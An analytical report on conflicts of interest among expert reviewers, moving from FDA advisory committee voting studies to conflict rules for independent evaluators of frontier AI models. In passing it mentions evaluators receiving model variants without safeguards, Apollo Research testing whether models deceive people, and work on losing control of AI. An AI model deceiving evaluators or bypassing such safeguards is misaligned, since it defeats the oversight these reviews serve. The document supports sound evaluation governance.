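She reported odds ratios, not risk ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor compared with members with no ties (p = 0.03). If members with no ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, those with ties only to the sponsor would have a 60% chance. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16, which could easily be chance (p = 0.48).

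Serving on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had the largest effect, with an odds ratio of 4.97 (p = 0.005), which would raise a 50% chance of voting yes to 83%. Owning a stake in the sponsor alone, or being its paid speaker, was also associated with more favourable votes. Fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were associated with less favourable votes. Results for particular kinds of tie are less reliable than the main result, because testing many combinations will produce some patterns by chance.

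A sensible explanation for the difference between exclusive and multiple ties is that a member who works for only one company may come to see its product as her own project, and she has no income from its rivals to lose. Pham-Kanter took this as a reason to treat ties differently. She told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and warned that simply counting them would lose good experts along with bad.

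But the study's headline figures don't show that the two groups voted differently from each other, only that one result was significant and the other was not. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that a gap as large as the one between 1.49 and 1.16 would arise by chance about four times in ten. An agency can reasonably treat exclusive ties to the sponsor as more worrying. It shouldn't assume that a second client removes a conflict, especially since such a rule would reward experts for taking more company money.

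*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022 and found mixed evidence on whether financial ties were associated with how members voted. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who spoke at meetings, where those with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of speaking in favour of the product.

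That association is large, but companies can produce it without changing anyone's mind by paying for patients and doctors who already like the drug to travel to the meeting. Lurie and colleagues found 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown in a speaker. A committee that hears mostly from these people gets a distorted picture of patients' experience, even if every speaker is sincere.

Treatment guidelines raise a similar problem because the experts who write them often work with the companies whose drugs they recommend. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) found only 12 relevant studies in three decades of literature. Most of the guidelines in those studies had authors with industry ties. But the review summarised the studies in words without calculating an overall effect, so it is better evidence that conflicts are common than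 that they change recommendations.

### Why expertise and ties are hard to separate

Companies and regulators often want the same experts. In the feasibility study of conflict-free panels, members with waivers had more expertise on average than other members. A doctor who has treated patients with an experimental drug in a company's trial has both a tie to the company and direct experience of the drug. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)* asks whether treating just ten patients would bias the doctor, and whether an agency should exclude a trial investigator who is one of the few experts in a rare disease.

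The overlap between expertise and industry ties can make ties appear to change votes when they do not. Suppose that ten specialists and ten generalists vote on a drug. The specialists understand its benefits better, so 80% of them vote yes, compared with 50% of the generalists. Money does not affect anyone's vote. Eight of the specialists have industry ties, but only two of the generalists do.

Among the ten people with ties, the expected number of yes votes is 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 7.4. Among the ten without ties, it is 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.5 = 5.6. The difference in expertise alone therefore makes people with ties appear 1.32 times as likely to vote yes, a bigger effect than Lurie's team found.

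An expert can also form an opinion of a drug before its maker pays them. A company choosing members for its advisory board will probably prefer experts who already think its drug is promising, and these experts would vote for it more often even if the company had never paid them. This may explain some of Pham-Kanter's large result for advisory boards.

Screening lowers estimates of how much conflicts affect votes. If the FDA excludes the advisory committee members with the largest conflicts, researchers can study only the milder conflicts that remain. Weak effects among the remaining members do not show that the excluded experts would have voted fairly. Members may also fail to declare some ties, so a study may count people with conflicts as having none.

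For these reasons, the voting studies are weak evidence of causation. They make it plausible that exclusive ties to a sponsor influence some votes, but can't establish how much. The randomised Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence, but it tested pollution auditors rather than expert reviewers.

### When one vote changes the outcome

A biased vote matters most when the rest of the committee is closely divided. Suppose a committee of 13 decides by simple majority and votes 7–6 for a drug. If one supporter would have voted no without her conflict of interest, the conflict changed the result. If the vote were 11–2, changing one vote would not affect the result.

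One member is decisive only if the other 12 split 6–6. When each of them independently has a 50% chance of voting yes, the probability of that split is:

C(12, 6) × 0.5¹² = 924 / 4,096 ≈ 23%

C(12, 6) is the number of ways to choose which six of the twelve members vote yes. If a financial tie raises the remaining member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60%, as in the example based on Pham-Kanter's figures, it changes the result only when the other twelve split evenly. The chance of that split is 23%, so the chance that the financial tie changes the result is 23% × 10%, or about one in 44.

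The risk is much lower for a drug with strong support. If the other members each have an 80% chance of voting yes, they split evenly only 1.6% of the time. An odds ratio of 1.49 would raise the conflicted member's chance of voting yes from 80% to about 86%. The conflict would change the result less than once in a thousand committee votes.

The effects of several conflicts can add up. If four of the 13 members have a 60% chance of voting yes and the other nine have a 50% chance, the probability that the committee approves the drug rises from 50% to 59%. These calculations assume that members vote independently, but in a real meeting a respected specialist might persuade others before the vote.

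Conflicted votes decided the outcome at a well-known 2005 meeting about three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. Reporters picked out this meeting because the result was so striking, so it doesn't show how often conflicted votes decide outcomes.

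A committee's majority usually matters even though its advice is not binding. Brennan (2019) reports in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* that about one in five FDA decisions on new drugs or safety goes against the committee's advice. The other decisions may not have depended on the vote, because agency staff may have reached the same view on their own.

### Have the rules reduced conflicts?

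Conflicts on the two main US vaccine committees fell sharply over 25 years. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, examined 99 voting meetings of the CDC's committee and 86 of the FDA's. On the CDC's committee, the average share of members who reported a conflict fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. It averaged 27.8% in the first eight years, or three or four members at a typical meeting, and 6.2% from 2016 onwards, or fewer than one member.

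On the FDA's committee, 11.1% of members reported conflicts in 2000. The figure stayed below 4% from 2010, and members reported no conflicts in ten of the 25 years. Research funding was the most common kind of conflict on the CDC's committee. Since 2016, fewer than 1% of members on either committee have had conflicts from consulting, shares or royalties.

The figures for the two committees are not directly comparable. The CDC's data include past and expected relationships, while the FDA's come from waivers, which cover only current interests. Both sets of data depend on what members chose to report.

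The researchers suggested that greater public scrutiny and the 2007 law limiting FDA waivers may have caused the decline. The law could have contributed to the decline at the FDA, but its cap did not apply to the CDC's committee, where the fall was larger. Scrutiny, changes in recruitment or the CDC's own policies must explain at least some of the decline.

Several of the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed found that conflicts among FDA committee members became less common after the 2007 law, while conflicts among public speakers showed no such trend. The FDA does not screen public speakers for conflicts, so they offer a rough idea of what might have happened among members without tighter rules. The difference suggests that the rules may have helped, but speakers and members are very different groups, and the comparison can't rule out other causes.

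Disclosure requirements alone seem to have had less effect. In January 2002, the FDA began asking committee members at meetings on specific products to announce the type and value of their conflicts. Lurie and colleagues found that members soon provided nearly all of these details, but the change had little effect on how many had conflicts or how many stepped aside. The policy did not require members to name competitors, and the share of conflicts for which the competitor was publicly named fell from 54% to 1%.

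Organisations may also fail to follow their own rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* compared the policies of bodies that write medical guidelines with the guidelines they published. Of 41 organisations that said most committee members must be free of conflicts, 25 had issued a guideline for which most members declared ties to companies. The number of organisations with a policy would therefore greatly overstate the number of committees that meet it.

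The causal evidence that US rules have made reviewers' conclusions more accurate is very weak, because none of these studies compared the quality of a committee's advice before and after a rule change. Even a real fall in conflicts does not prove that decisions improved. Ties through advocacy groups have also received less attention. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined FDA committee members who were active in advocacy groups that take company money. A representative could have no personal income from the sponsor and still depend on an organisation that the sponsor funds.

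### When disclosure makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. Disclosure is meant to help people discount the advice, but they found that people do not discount biased advice enough and that disclosure can lead advisers to exaggerate more.

They offered two explanations. An adviser who has disclosed her conflict may feel morally free to pursue her own interest, since the client has been warned. She may also exaggerate her advice because she expects the client to discount it.

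Suppose an adviser earns more if a client overestimates the price of a house. Without disclosure, she exaggerates by $10,000 and the client subtracts $2,000, leaving an error of $8,000. After disclosure, the client becomes more suspicious and subtracts $6,000. But if the adviser now exaggerates by $20,000, the error grows to $14,000. Disclosure reduces the error only if it increases the amount the client subtracts by more than it increases the exaggeration.

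*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports this pattern in the researchers' later experiments with house prices. Advisers whose conflicts had been disclosed gave much more inflated advice, and recipients did not correct for this enough. The researchers still favoured transparency, but not as a substitute for removing the conflict.

Real advisers also have reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tested this in an experiment where advisers told clients how much jars of coins were worth and had a reason to overstate the value of one jar. They concluded that mandatory disclosure could still make matters worse, and that it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition is less likely to help in safety reviews, because experts compete for business from the companies that hire them, and even a careful reader of their reports cannot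 take that business away.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, especially when combined with feedback, sanctions or professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020) argued in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. In medicine, an adviser may sincerely believe her biased advice, and a listener who sees no sign of dishonesty may trust her despite the disclosure.

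These laboratory experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the voting studies, but they involved one-off exchanges between strangers, which differ from the work of a drug committee. Committee members can question each other and read the data themselves, and they do not normally earn more for persuading their colleagues. Disclosure might therefore do less harm in a committee, though the experiments do not show that it does any good there.

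Disclosure could still discourage people from accepting conflicts. The original experiments could not test this because advisers had no way to avoid the conflict. The Milbank Quarterly reported that shortly before the Open Payments database opened to the public, the social medicine scholar David Rothman predicted that doctors might become less willing to take the money. For this to work, experts need to know before they accept a payment that the public will see it, so an announcement at the start of a meeting comes too late.

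### How agencies could get better evidence

Researchers could learn more by following the same expert across many votes. If she supports products more often when their makers pay her than when they do not, her general expertise and attitude to industry cannot explain the difference. Her knowledge of particular products still might explain it, so researchers would also need to check when each payment began and whether she had already published an opinion on the product.

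Agencies hold much of the data needed to study whether conflicts change reviewers' conclusions. The FDA refused a freedom of information request from Lurie and colleagues for its disclosure forms, so they had to rely on what members announced at meetings. An agency could give researchers confidential access to declarations and voting records, including those of experts it had excluded. It could then learn which ties predict unusual votes and adjust its thresholds accordingly.

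## Conflict rules now written for reviewers of AI safety evaluations

Most conflict-of-interest rules for people who review AI developers' safety evidence date from late 2025 or 2026. The most specific are those that evaluators wrote for themselves. Several American states have passed laws on outside reviewers, and the European Union has requirements for the experts who advise its regulators.

### What an AI reviewer receives

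A reviewer of an AI model usually receives the model, or at least a way to send it questions, while a drug reviewer receives a file about a product that will not change during the review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators have tested models through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and collect its answers. Some also get a variant without the usual safeguards, which helps them find out what the model could do if somebody bypassed them.

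The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, divides a typical risk assessment into two stages. The first covers what the model can do, and the second covers whether the safeguards are good enough. An outsider can check either stage. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can plan a cyberattack, then try to get the public version to help with one.

Sometimes the reviewer receives a written argument instead. A risk report sets out a developer's reasons for thinking a danger is small, and a safety case does the same in a more structured form. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a section of a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read that section and some non-public material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the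 report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) published the original review beside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and explained the differences so that readers can see what changed after the developer responded.

Embedded evaluators get the most access. They may use a developer's internal systems, interview its staff, and read incident logs and board minutes. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting such evaluators, after METR had tried the arrangement at Anthropic.

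### Why rules for drug reviewers don't fit

Leading AI developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). At that pace, a developer would release about six models in the year that the FDA typically takes to decide on a new drug. An evaluator can hardly repeat its full conflict screening for each model, but it could keep a current declaration from each staff member, organised by developer, and ask only about changes when a test begins.

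In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warned that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. Declarations of interests also go out of date, since a reviewer with no ties to a developer in March may be applying for a job there in May.

Developers also control access to their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how they decide who may examine a model and in what form. The FDA can withdraw a company's approval if it withholds a required study, but most AI evaluators have no comparable power. Researchers who probe a model without permission may lose their access or face legal threats, so some have called for a "safe harbour", a legal protection for good-faith testing. Developers' control over access adds to the pressure on evaluators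 to keep a developer's goodwill.

Testing methods are also less settled for AI than for drugs, so evaluators have more discretion. Under the National Academies' standard, a financial tie is therefore more worrying here than in a routine laboratory test with a fixed protocol.

Conflict rules also can't make up for poor evidence. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from the best current practice to an audit that could rule out serious deception by the developer. They consider the top two levels unachievable for now. At the lower levels the reviewer relies more on what the company tells her, so even a reviewer with no conflict could be misled.

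The pool of reviewers is small. Kalkar and colleagues report that it overlaps heavily with developers' staff and that the two groups often share friends, professional contacts and views about which risks matter. They offer no test for the bias this could produce, but call for more research on how to detect it.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, issued a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The speakers at the Forum's launch event came from METR, the RAND Corporation, the biosecurity group SecureBio and others.

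According to Kalkar and colleagues, its rule on shareholdings is that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family members hold direct equity in it. As they describe it, the rule has no minimum value, so an evaluator with $12,000 of shares would have to step aside, although the FDA would let a committee member with the same holding vote.

A strict rule makes sense here because many evaluators come from AI companies, which often pay staff partly in shares. An engineer who joined a developer early may have shares worth more than she will ever earn as an evaluator. If the company is private, she may be unable to sell them quickly, and then the only practical remedy is to assign someone else to the review.

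The word "direct" leaves out indirect financial interests. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic, so their shareholders have a stake in how outsiders judge its models. That stake would be tiny for someone with $5,000 of Amazon shares, and a rule covering it would exclude many people for little benefit. But a former Google engineer with $2 million of Google shares has more reason to care. A value threshold for indirect holdings would distinguish the two.

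A bigger omission in the rule, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, is that it doesn't cover financial interests in a developer's competitors. Someone with a large holding in Google could test an OpenAI model despite having a reason to find fault with it. The FDA counts interests in close competitors, and this practice would be easy to apply to AI because only a few companies build the most capable models.

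The rule also covers individuals rather than their employers. If an evaluation organisation gets most of its income from one developer, replacing one staff member with another does not reduce the pressure on either.

### Apollo Research's four rules

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, takes payment from developers. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation and says that the organization generally asks for a fair market price. It also gives four rules from Apollo's internal policy.

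One rule bars pay that depends on the result, so a developer could not promise Apollo an extra $50,000 if a model passed. But an evaluator paid a flat fee may still hope for another contract, and similar hopes seem to have distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat.

Apollo may not accept grants or investments, outside its evaluation contracts, from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Without such a rule, a developer could pay $100,000 for a test and add a $1 million grant for "general research". The rule does not limit how much Apollo can earn from the contracts, so an evaluator could follow it and still depend on one developer for half its budget. It also leaves open whether Apollo could sell a developer advice on fixing the problems Apollo had found.

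Apollo recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation. This may be broader than the AEF-1 rule on equity because it could cover a consulting fee or a job offer. Apollo does not define a financial interest, say who decides whether someone has one, or say whether a spouse's interests count.

Under one rule, Apollo should refuse work that would misrepresent its research. This would apply if, for example, a developer wanted to publicise a favourable test and leave out an unfavourable one. The rule is valuable because a biased summary can mislead people even if the underlying evaluation was sound.

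Apollo's publishing policy makes its judgments harder to check from outside. Every new project starts at the most restrictive level of secrecy, and staff have to justify sharing more. This is a reasonable precaution when a test might reveal how to do something dangerous. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, has also pointed to reasons for withholding sensitive details such as datasets about chemical or biological weapons. But readers who can't see the full evaluation have to rely more on the evaluator's independence, so they have a greater need to see its complete conflict policy.

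### METR's refusal of company money

METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on AI models. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it is not allowed to accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

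A well-known evaluator can therefore fund a lot of work without developers' fees, but others may find this harder. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* called philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient for the growing demand.

METR uses significant amounts of free "tokens", the units of text by which developers charge for their models. If an evaluator would otherwise have to pay a developer $3 million a year for this use, losing the free tokens would cost it as much as losing a $3 million grant. METR is open about the arrangement. A policy could reduce the dependence by having developers promise access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator publishes.

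METR's summary of its donation rules covers people who work for leading AI companies but does not mention former employees or investors. A donor who left a developer last year and still owns $20 million of its shares may care more about a favourable review than a junior employee does. METR's full conflict-of-interest policy, which is separate from the summary, may cover such donors.

The AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI. This contract raises the separate issue of independence from regulators. It gives METR no reason to favour a developer, but it might make METR slower to criticise the office's own methods.

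When METR assesses a company, it commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing any that remain in its report. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* likewise treats signalling potential conflicts as a minimum for evaluators. METR is right to put reducing conflicts first, because disclosure led advisers to give more biased advice in the experiments. Disclosing a conflict in the report is also more useful to readers than a general statement on a website, because they can see which judgments the conflict may have affected.

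### Testing the rules on one evaluator

Suppose an evaluation organisation wants to assign a researcher to test a new OpenAI model. She left OpenAI fourteen months ago and has sold her shares, but her husband still owns $8,000 worth. She may apply to return next year. OpenAI's contracts provide half of her organisation's income.

Her husband's shares would keep her off the evaluation under AEF-1. At Apollo, her eligibility would depend on whether Apollo treats his interest as hers. If he sold the shares, that problem would disappear under both sets of rules.

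Her old job is harder to deal with because neither Apollo's published rules nor METR's summary includes a look-back period. She would probably pass the FDA's one-year test but not the European Medicines Agency's three-year one. A shorter period may be enough for her technical work, since a developer can release several generations of models in three years and she may have had no part in the one under review. But her friendships and her hopes of returning could last much longer.

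A reviewer who is only thinking about applying for a job would not have a conflict of interest under federal ethics law, but could have one under the European Medicines Agency's rule on intended jobs. An AI evaluator could easily adopt that rule.

Apollo's four rules would allow the organisation's income from OpenAI if it came from evaluation contracts. METR would not take the money. Neither approach is clearly better in every case, because a well-paid evaluator with ten clients may depend less on OpenAI than a donation-funded one that needs access to OpenAI's models. But an organisation that gets half its income from one developer would find it hard to publish a harsh review of that developer.

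### What developers promise their reviewers

The three leading developers' safety policies mention outside evaluation cautiously. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, provides for external parties to test capability and alignment "as appropriate". Google DeepMind's framework uses the same qualification, and OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". These phrases let the developer decide whether a model needs an outside evaluator, and they set no test for conflicts of interest.

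The more detailed terms are in contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees these contracts, and that developers can substantially influence a review's timing, scope and publication. A developer might give an evaluator five days with a model or insist on approving the report. Such terms could affect the conclusions but would not appear on a declaration of financial interests.

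Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered embedded evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of internal risk teams. In October 2026 the company promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks". Kalkar and colleagues criticised that wording as vague. The criticism is reasonable, since the developer and the evaluator may disagree about how much access is enough.

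Charnock and colleagues recommend settling such disagreements in advance. Under their proposal, the developer would have to give the evaluator any further information she requested or tell her its specific reason for refusing. The developer could remove sensitive details from the public report, but not findings just because they looked bad. The evaluator would keep editorial control and would say whether any deletion mattered to her conclusions.

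They also propose a safeguard against evaluators growing too close to the company. An evaluator based there permanently can follow changes as they happen, but after a year she may be reluctant to embarrass the people she shares an office with. Colleagues who work elsewhere would therefore review her findings from time to time.

Charnock and colleagues also mention cooling-off periods, but as a way to protect the developer's trade secrets. Such a rule might stop an evaluator from leaving OpenAI's offices to work for Google. To protect the review, a rule would also have to stop her from taking a job at OpenAI soon after giving it a favourable report.

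Brundage and colleagues come closer to this by proposing cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between industry and audit roles. Their summary does not specify how long the periods should last. The length would affect people in the field, including the paper's lead author. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams before he headed AVERI, an AI auditing institute launched in January 2026, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). He has unusual knowledge of how a developer works, but when he would be free to review OpenAI could depend on whether the period is one year or three.

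### Laws and bills in the United States

American lawmakers have started to regulate the reviewers themselves. Many of the measures use the term "independent verification organisation" for an expert body that a government approves to check AI systems. The main ones differ in whether developers have to submit to a review and who approves the reviewer:

| Measure | Status | Is a review compulsory? | Who approves reviewers |
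|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No body specified |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No, it regulates auditors | Auditors register with the same agency by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, it sets up a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection |
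| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, every six months | Department of Commerce |

Illinois imposes the strongest duty. According to MINT, from 1 January 2028 developers of the most advanced models will have to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent" of these developers.

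The second requirement is hard to apply because the law requires the developer to hire the auditor. If any fee made an auditor financially dependent, nobody could do the work. A more practical reading would limit the share of the auditor's income that comes from one developer, as EFSA limits private funding to 25% of an expert's research budget. Suppose an audit costs $1.5 million. That would be 15% of the income of a firm with $10 million in revenue, but half the income of a specialist group with $3 million. A 25% limit would therefore allow the larger firm to do the audit and exclude the specialist group, even if the specialist group understood the model better.

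The Illinois audit also covers the developer's compliance with the law, which requires it to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor could confirm that a developer had met its legal duties without independently testing the model or repeating any of the developer's experiments.

**California** has tried to build a supply of trustworthy reviewers before requiring anyone to use them. Under SB 813, organisations earn a state designation by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Organisations that want to act as verification organisations must have it by 2028. The agency will need to decide what counts as proof of independence, and a good first measure would be the share of an applicant's income that comes from its largest client. The separate register under AB 1405 will list auditors publicly, but registration does not make an auditor independent.

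Connecticut's pilot lets the state choose up to five organisations to check AI systems against its risk standards. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to take part, but it also makes a favourable review more valuable to them. An AI company facing a $10 million lawsuit over harm to a customer will care a great deal about which organisation reviews its system.

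The federal FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to undergo a review every six months by an organisation that the Department of Commerce has licensed. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would also require reviews twice a year, and would protect licensed reviewers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Reviewers need some protection, since a developer with billions of dollars could ruin a small nonprofit in court. But the draft would also protect careless reviewers, so the licensing body would need the power to punish poor work.

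Two other states have gone less far. Virginia commissioned a study of the idea in April 2026. An Ohio bill, introduced in December 2025, would create a voluntary licence for organisations that are independent of the AI industry. The state could revoke the licence if an organisation lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. This would set a clearer penalty than a general promise to avoid conflicts does, because the organisation would lose something of value.

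By October 2026, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill. Kalkar and colleagues say it would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under such a law, a single evaluator's judgment could determine whether the government may intervene, so the rules on who chooses and pays the evaluator would matter at least as much as the threshold.

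### The European Union's two standards

The EU has a general requirement for evaluators whom developers choose and a more specific one for experts whom the European Commission appoints. The first is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models.

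The Code excuses a developer from using an outside evaluator if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the developer started looking early but could not appoint anyone suitable. Keeping a public call open for 20 business days is one example of such a search. This second exception works like a waiver for a shortage of experts. It avoids letting in a conflicted reviewer but leaves the model without an outside test, so the Commission should check how widely the developer searched and what terms it offered.

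The second standard applies to the scientific panel that advises the Commission on the AI Act. Under Article 68, its members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must also draw up declarations of interests, which are public, as at the European Medicines Agency.

"Any provider" is broad. A university hospital that puts its own AI system into use might count as one, and the Commission could then face the problem that arose in *Pharma Mar*. It could avoid excluding the hospital's whole staff by looking only at the part of the institution where the expert works, as the EU's highest court did in that case.

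The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts who meet the panel's criteria. Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, supported draft rules that would let these evaluations cover model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and any access the developer gives its own employees. A legal right to access helps keep evaluators independent, because a developer can no longer use access to reward friendly evaluators and punish critical ones. Under the Act, the Commission can fine developers who refuse access, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models start on 2 August 2026.

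No comparable European body approves the evaluators that developers hire. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a taskforce to vet third-party evaluators, review them periodically and check their methods. If the taskforce operated under Article 68, its members would have to be independent of industry too.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

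Kalkar and colleagues objected that the accord endorses self-regulation, and compared the present market to credit ratings before 2008. The comparison fits because most AI reviews now start with a developer inviting an evaluator of its choice. The accord could still help if it gets companies used to outside auditors before the law requires them. But a company that disliked its auditor could presumably hire a more lenient one the next year without breaking the law.

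### The gaps in the rules

The table below compares the rules on seven points. A dash marks an empty cell. A question mark replaces the dash where the entry comes from a summary or a single article, because a longer published text may contain a rule.

| Rules | Equity | Other business | Pay that depends on the result | Look-back | Cooling-off | Public disclosure | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
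| AEF-1 | No direct equity, including family's | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Apollo Research | Recusal for a financial interest | No grants or investments outside contracts | Banned | — | — | — | — |
| METR | ? | No company funding, but free tokens | No company pay | ? | ? | Remaining conflicts, in its reports | ? |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Financially independent" | ? | ? | ? | ? | Audit summary | ? |
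| California SB 813 | "Independence" | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Ohio HB 628 (bill) | Independent of the AI industry | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Loss of licence |
| EU Code of Practice | "Independent" | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| EU scientific panel | Independent of AI providers | ? | ? | ? | ? | Declarations of interests | ? |

California's AB 1405, Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER AI Act would have question marks in every column. The accord would too.

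The columns for look-back and cooling-off periods are empty. This is the most serious gap, because people often move between developers and evaluators. A look-back rule could bar evaluators from reviewing a company they had worked for in the past two years, and a cooling-off rule could bar them from joining a company for a year after reviewing it. The cooling-off rule would be expensive for staff whom developers want to hire, so evaluators might have to pay them more or lose some.

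Sanctions are the next weakest part of these rules. Apollo and METR can discipline their own staff, but neither published summary explains what would happen if the organisation itself broke its rules. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body inspect a sample of each evaluator's work, stop giving new assignments to evaluators with serious or repeated failings, and withdraw their designation if necessary. They would also bar evaluators from selling repair or advisory services to the companies they review, a restriction borrowed from financial auditing.

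Rules on individual reviewers would still let the developer choose and pay the organisation they work for. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for developers to pool money in an assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first capital. But the forum belongs to the developers, so developers could still favour evaluators who were easy on the industry as a whole.

Kalkar and colleagues would instead make contributions compulsory and give developers no part in running the fund. A separate administrator would choose the evaluator and pay for completed stages of work. A developer could object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict or a missing qualification, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. An evaluator paid for each failure would have a reason to exaggerate minor ones.

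## Judging whether an AI safety review is independent

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* covered both announcements. The letter's conditions are a convenient test of Anthropic's agreement with Accenture.

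### Accenture at Anthropic

Under the letter's minimum conditions, AI developers should not own or govern an evaluator. The evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with them or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture is a publicly traded company with its own board, so ownership is not a problem. Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly because the work was important and urgent, but that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, though it is unclear how much of Anthropic's share Accenture will receive as fees. Direct payment doesn't break the letter's rule, which forbids only rewards that depend on findings, but Accenture will still want Anthropic to renew the arrangement.

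The agreement fails the condition on other business. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* reports that Anthropic called this its "largest ever deployment". TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership* reports that the partnership runs for three years on undisclosed terms, so outsiders can't compare its value with that of the evaluation work. Accenture also sells Cyber.AI, a security product it launched with Anthropic. If Faculty reported that Claude's cyber safeguards were weak, it could hurt sales at Accenture, its parent company.

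Accenture has a similar partnership with OpenAI, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted. A harsh report on Anthropic might therefore help another of Accenture's partners, but there is no reason to assume the two interests cancel out.

Anthropic said it chose Accenture because the firm helps businesses and governments deploy AI and so understands how they use it in practice, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The expertise is real, but some of it presumably comes from the commercial work that creates the conflict. It helps to apply the FDA's test for waivers, which is whether the agency needs this particular expert. Few firms may know as much as Accenture about how large companies use Claude. But Accenture's work also includes red-teaming (trying to make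 a model misbehave) and checking whether models behave as intended, which other evaluators can do. Anthropic could have asked Accenture to advise on business use and left the safety judgments to an evaluator that doesn't sell Anthropic's products.

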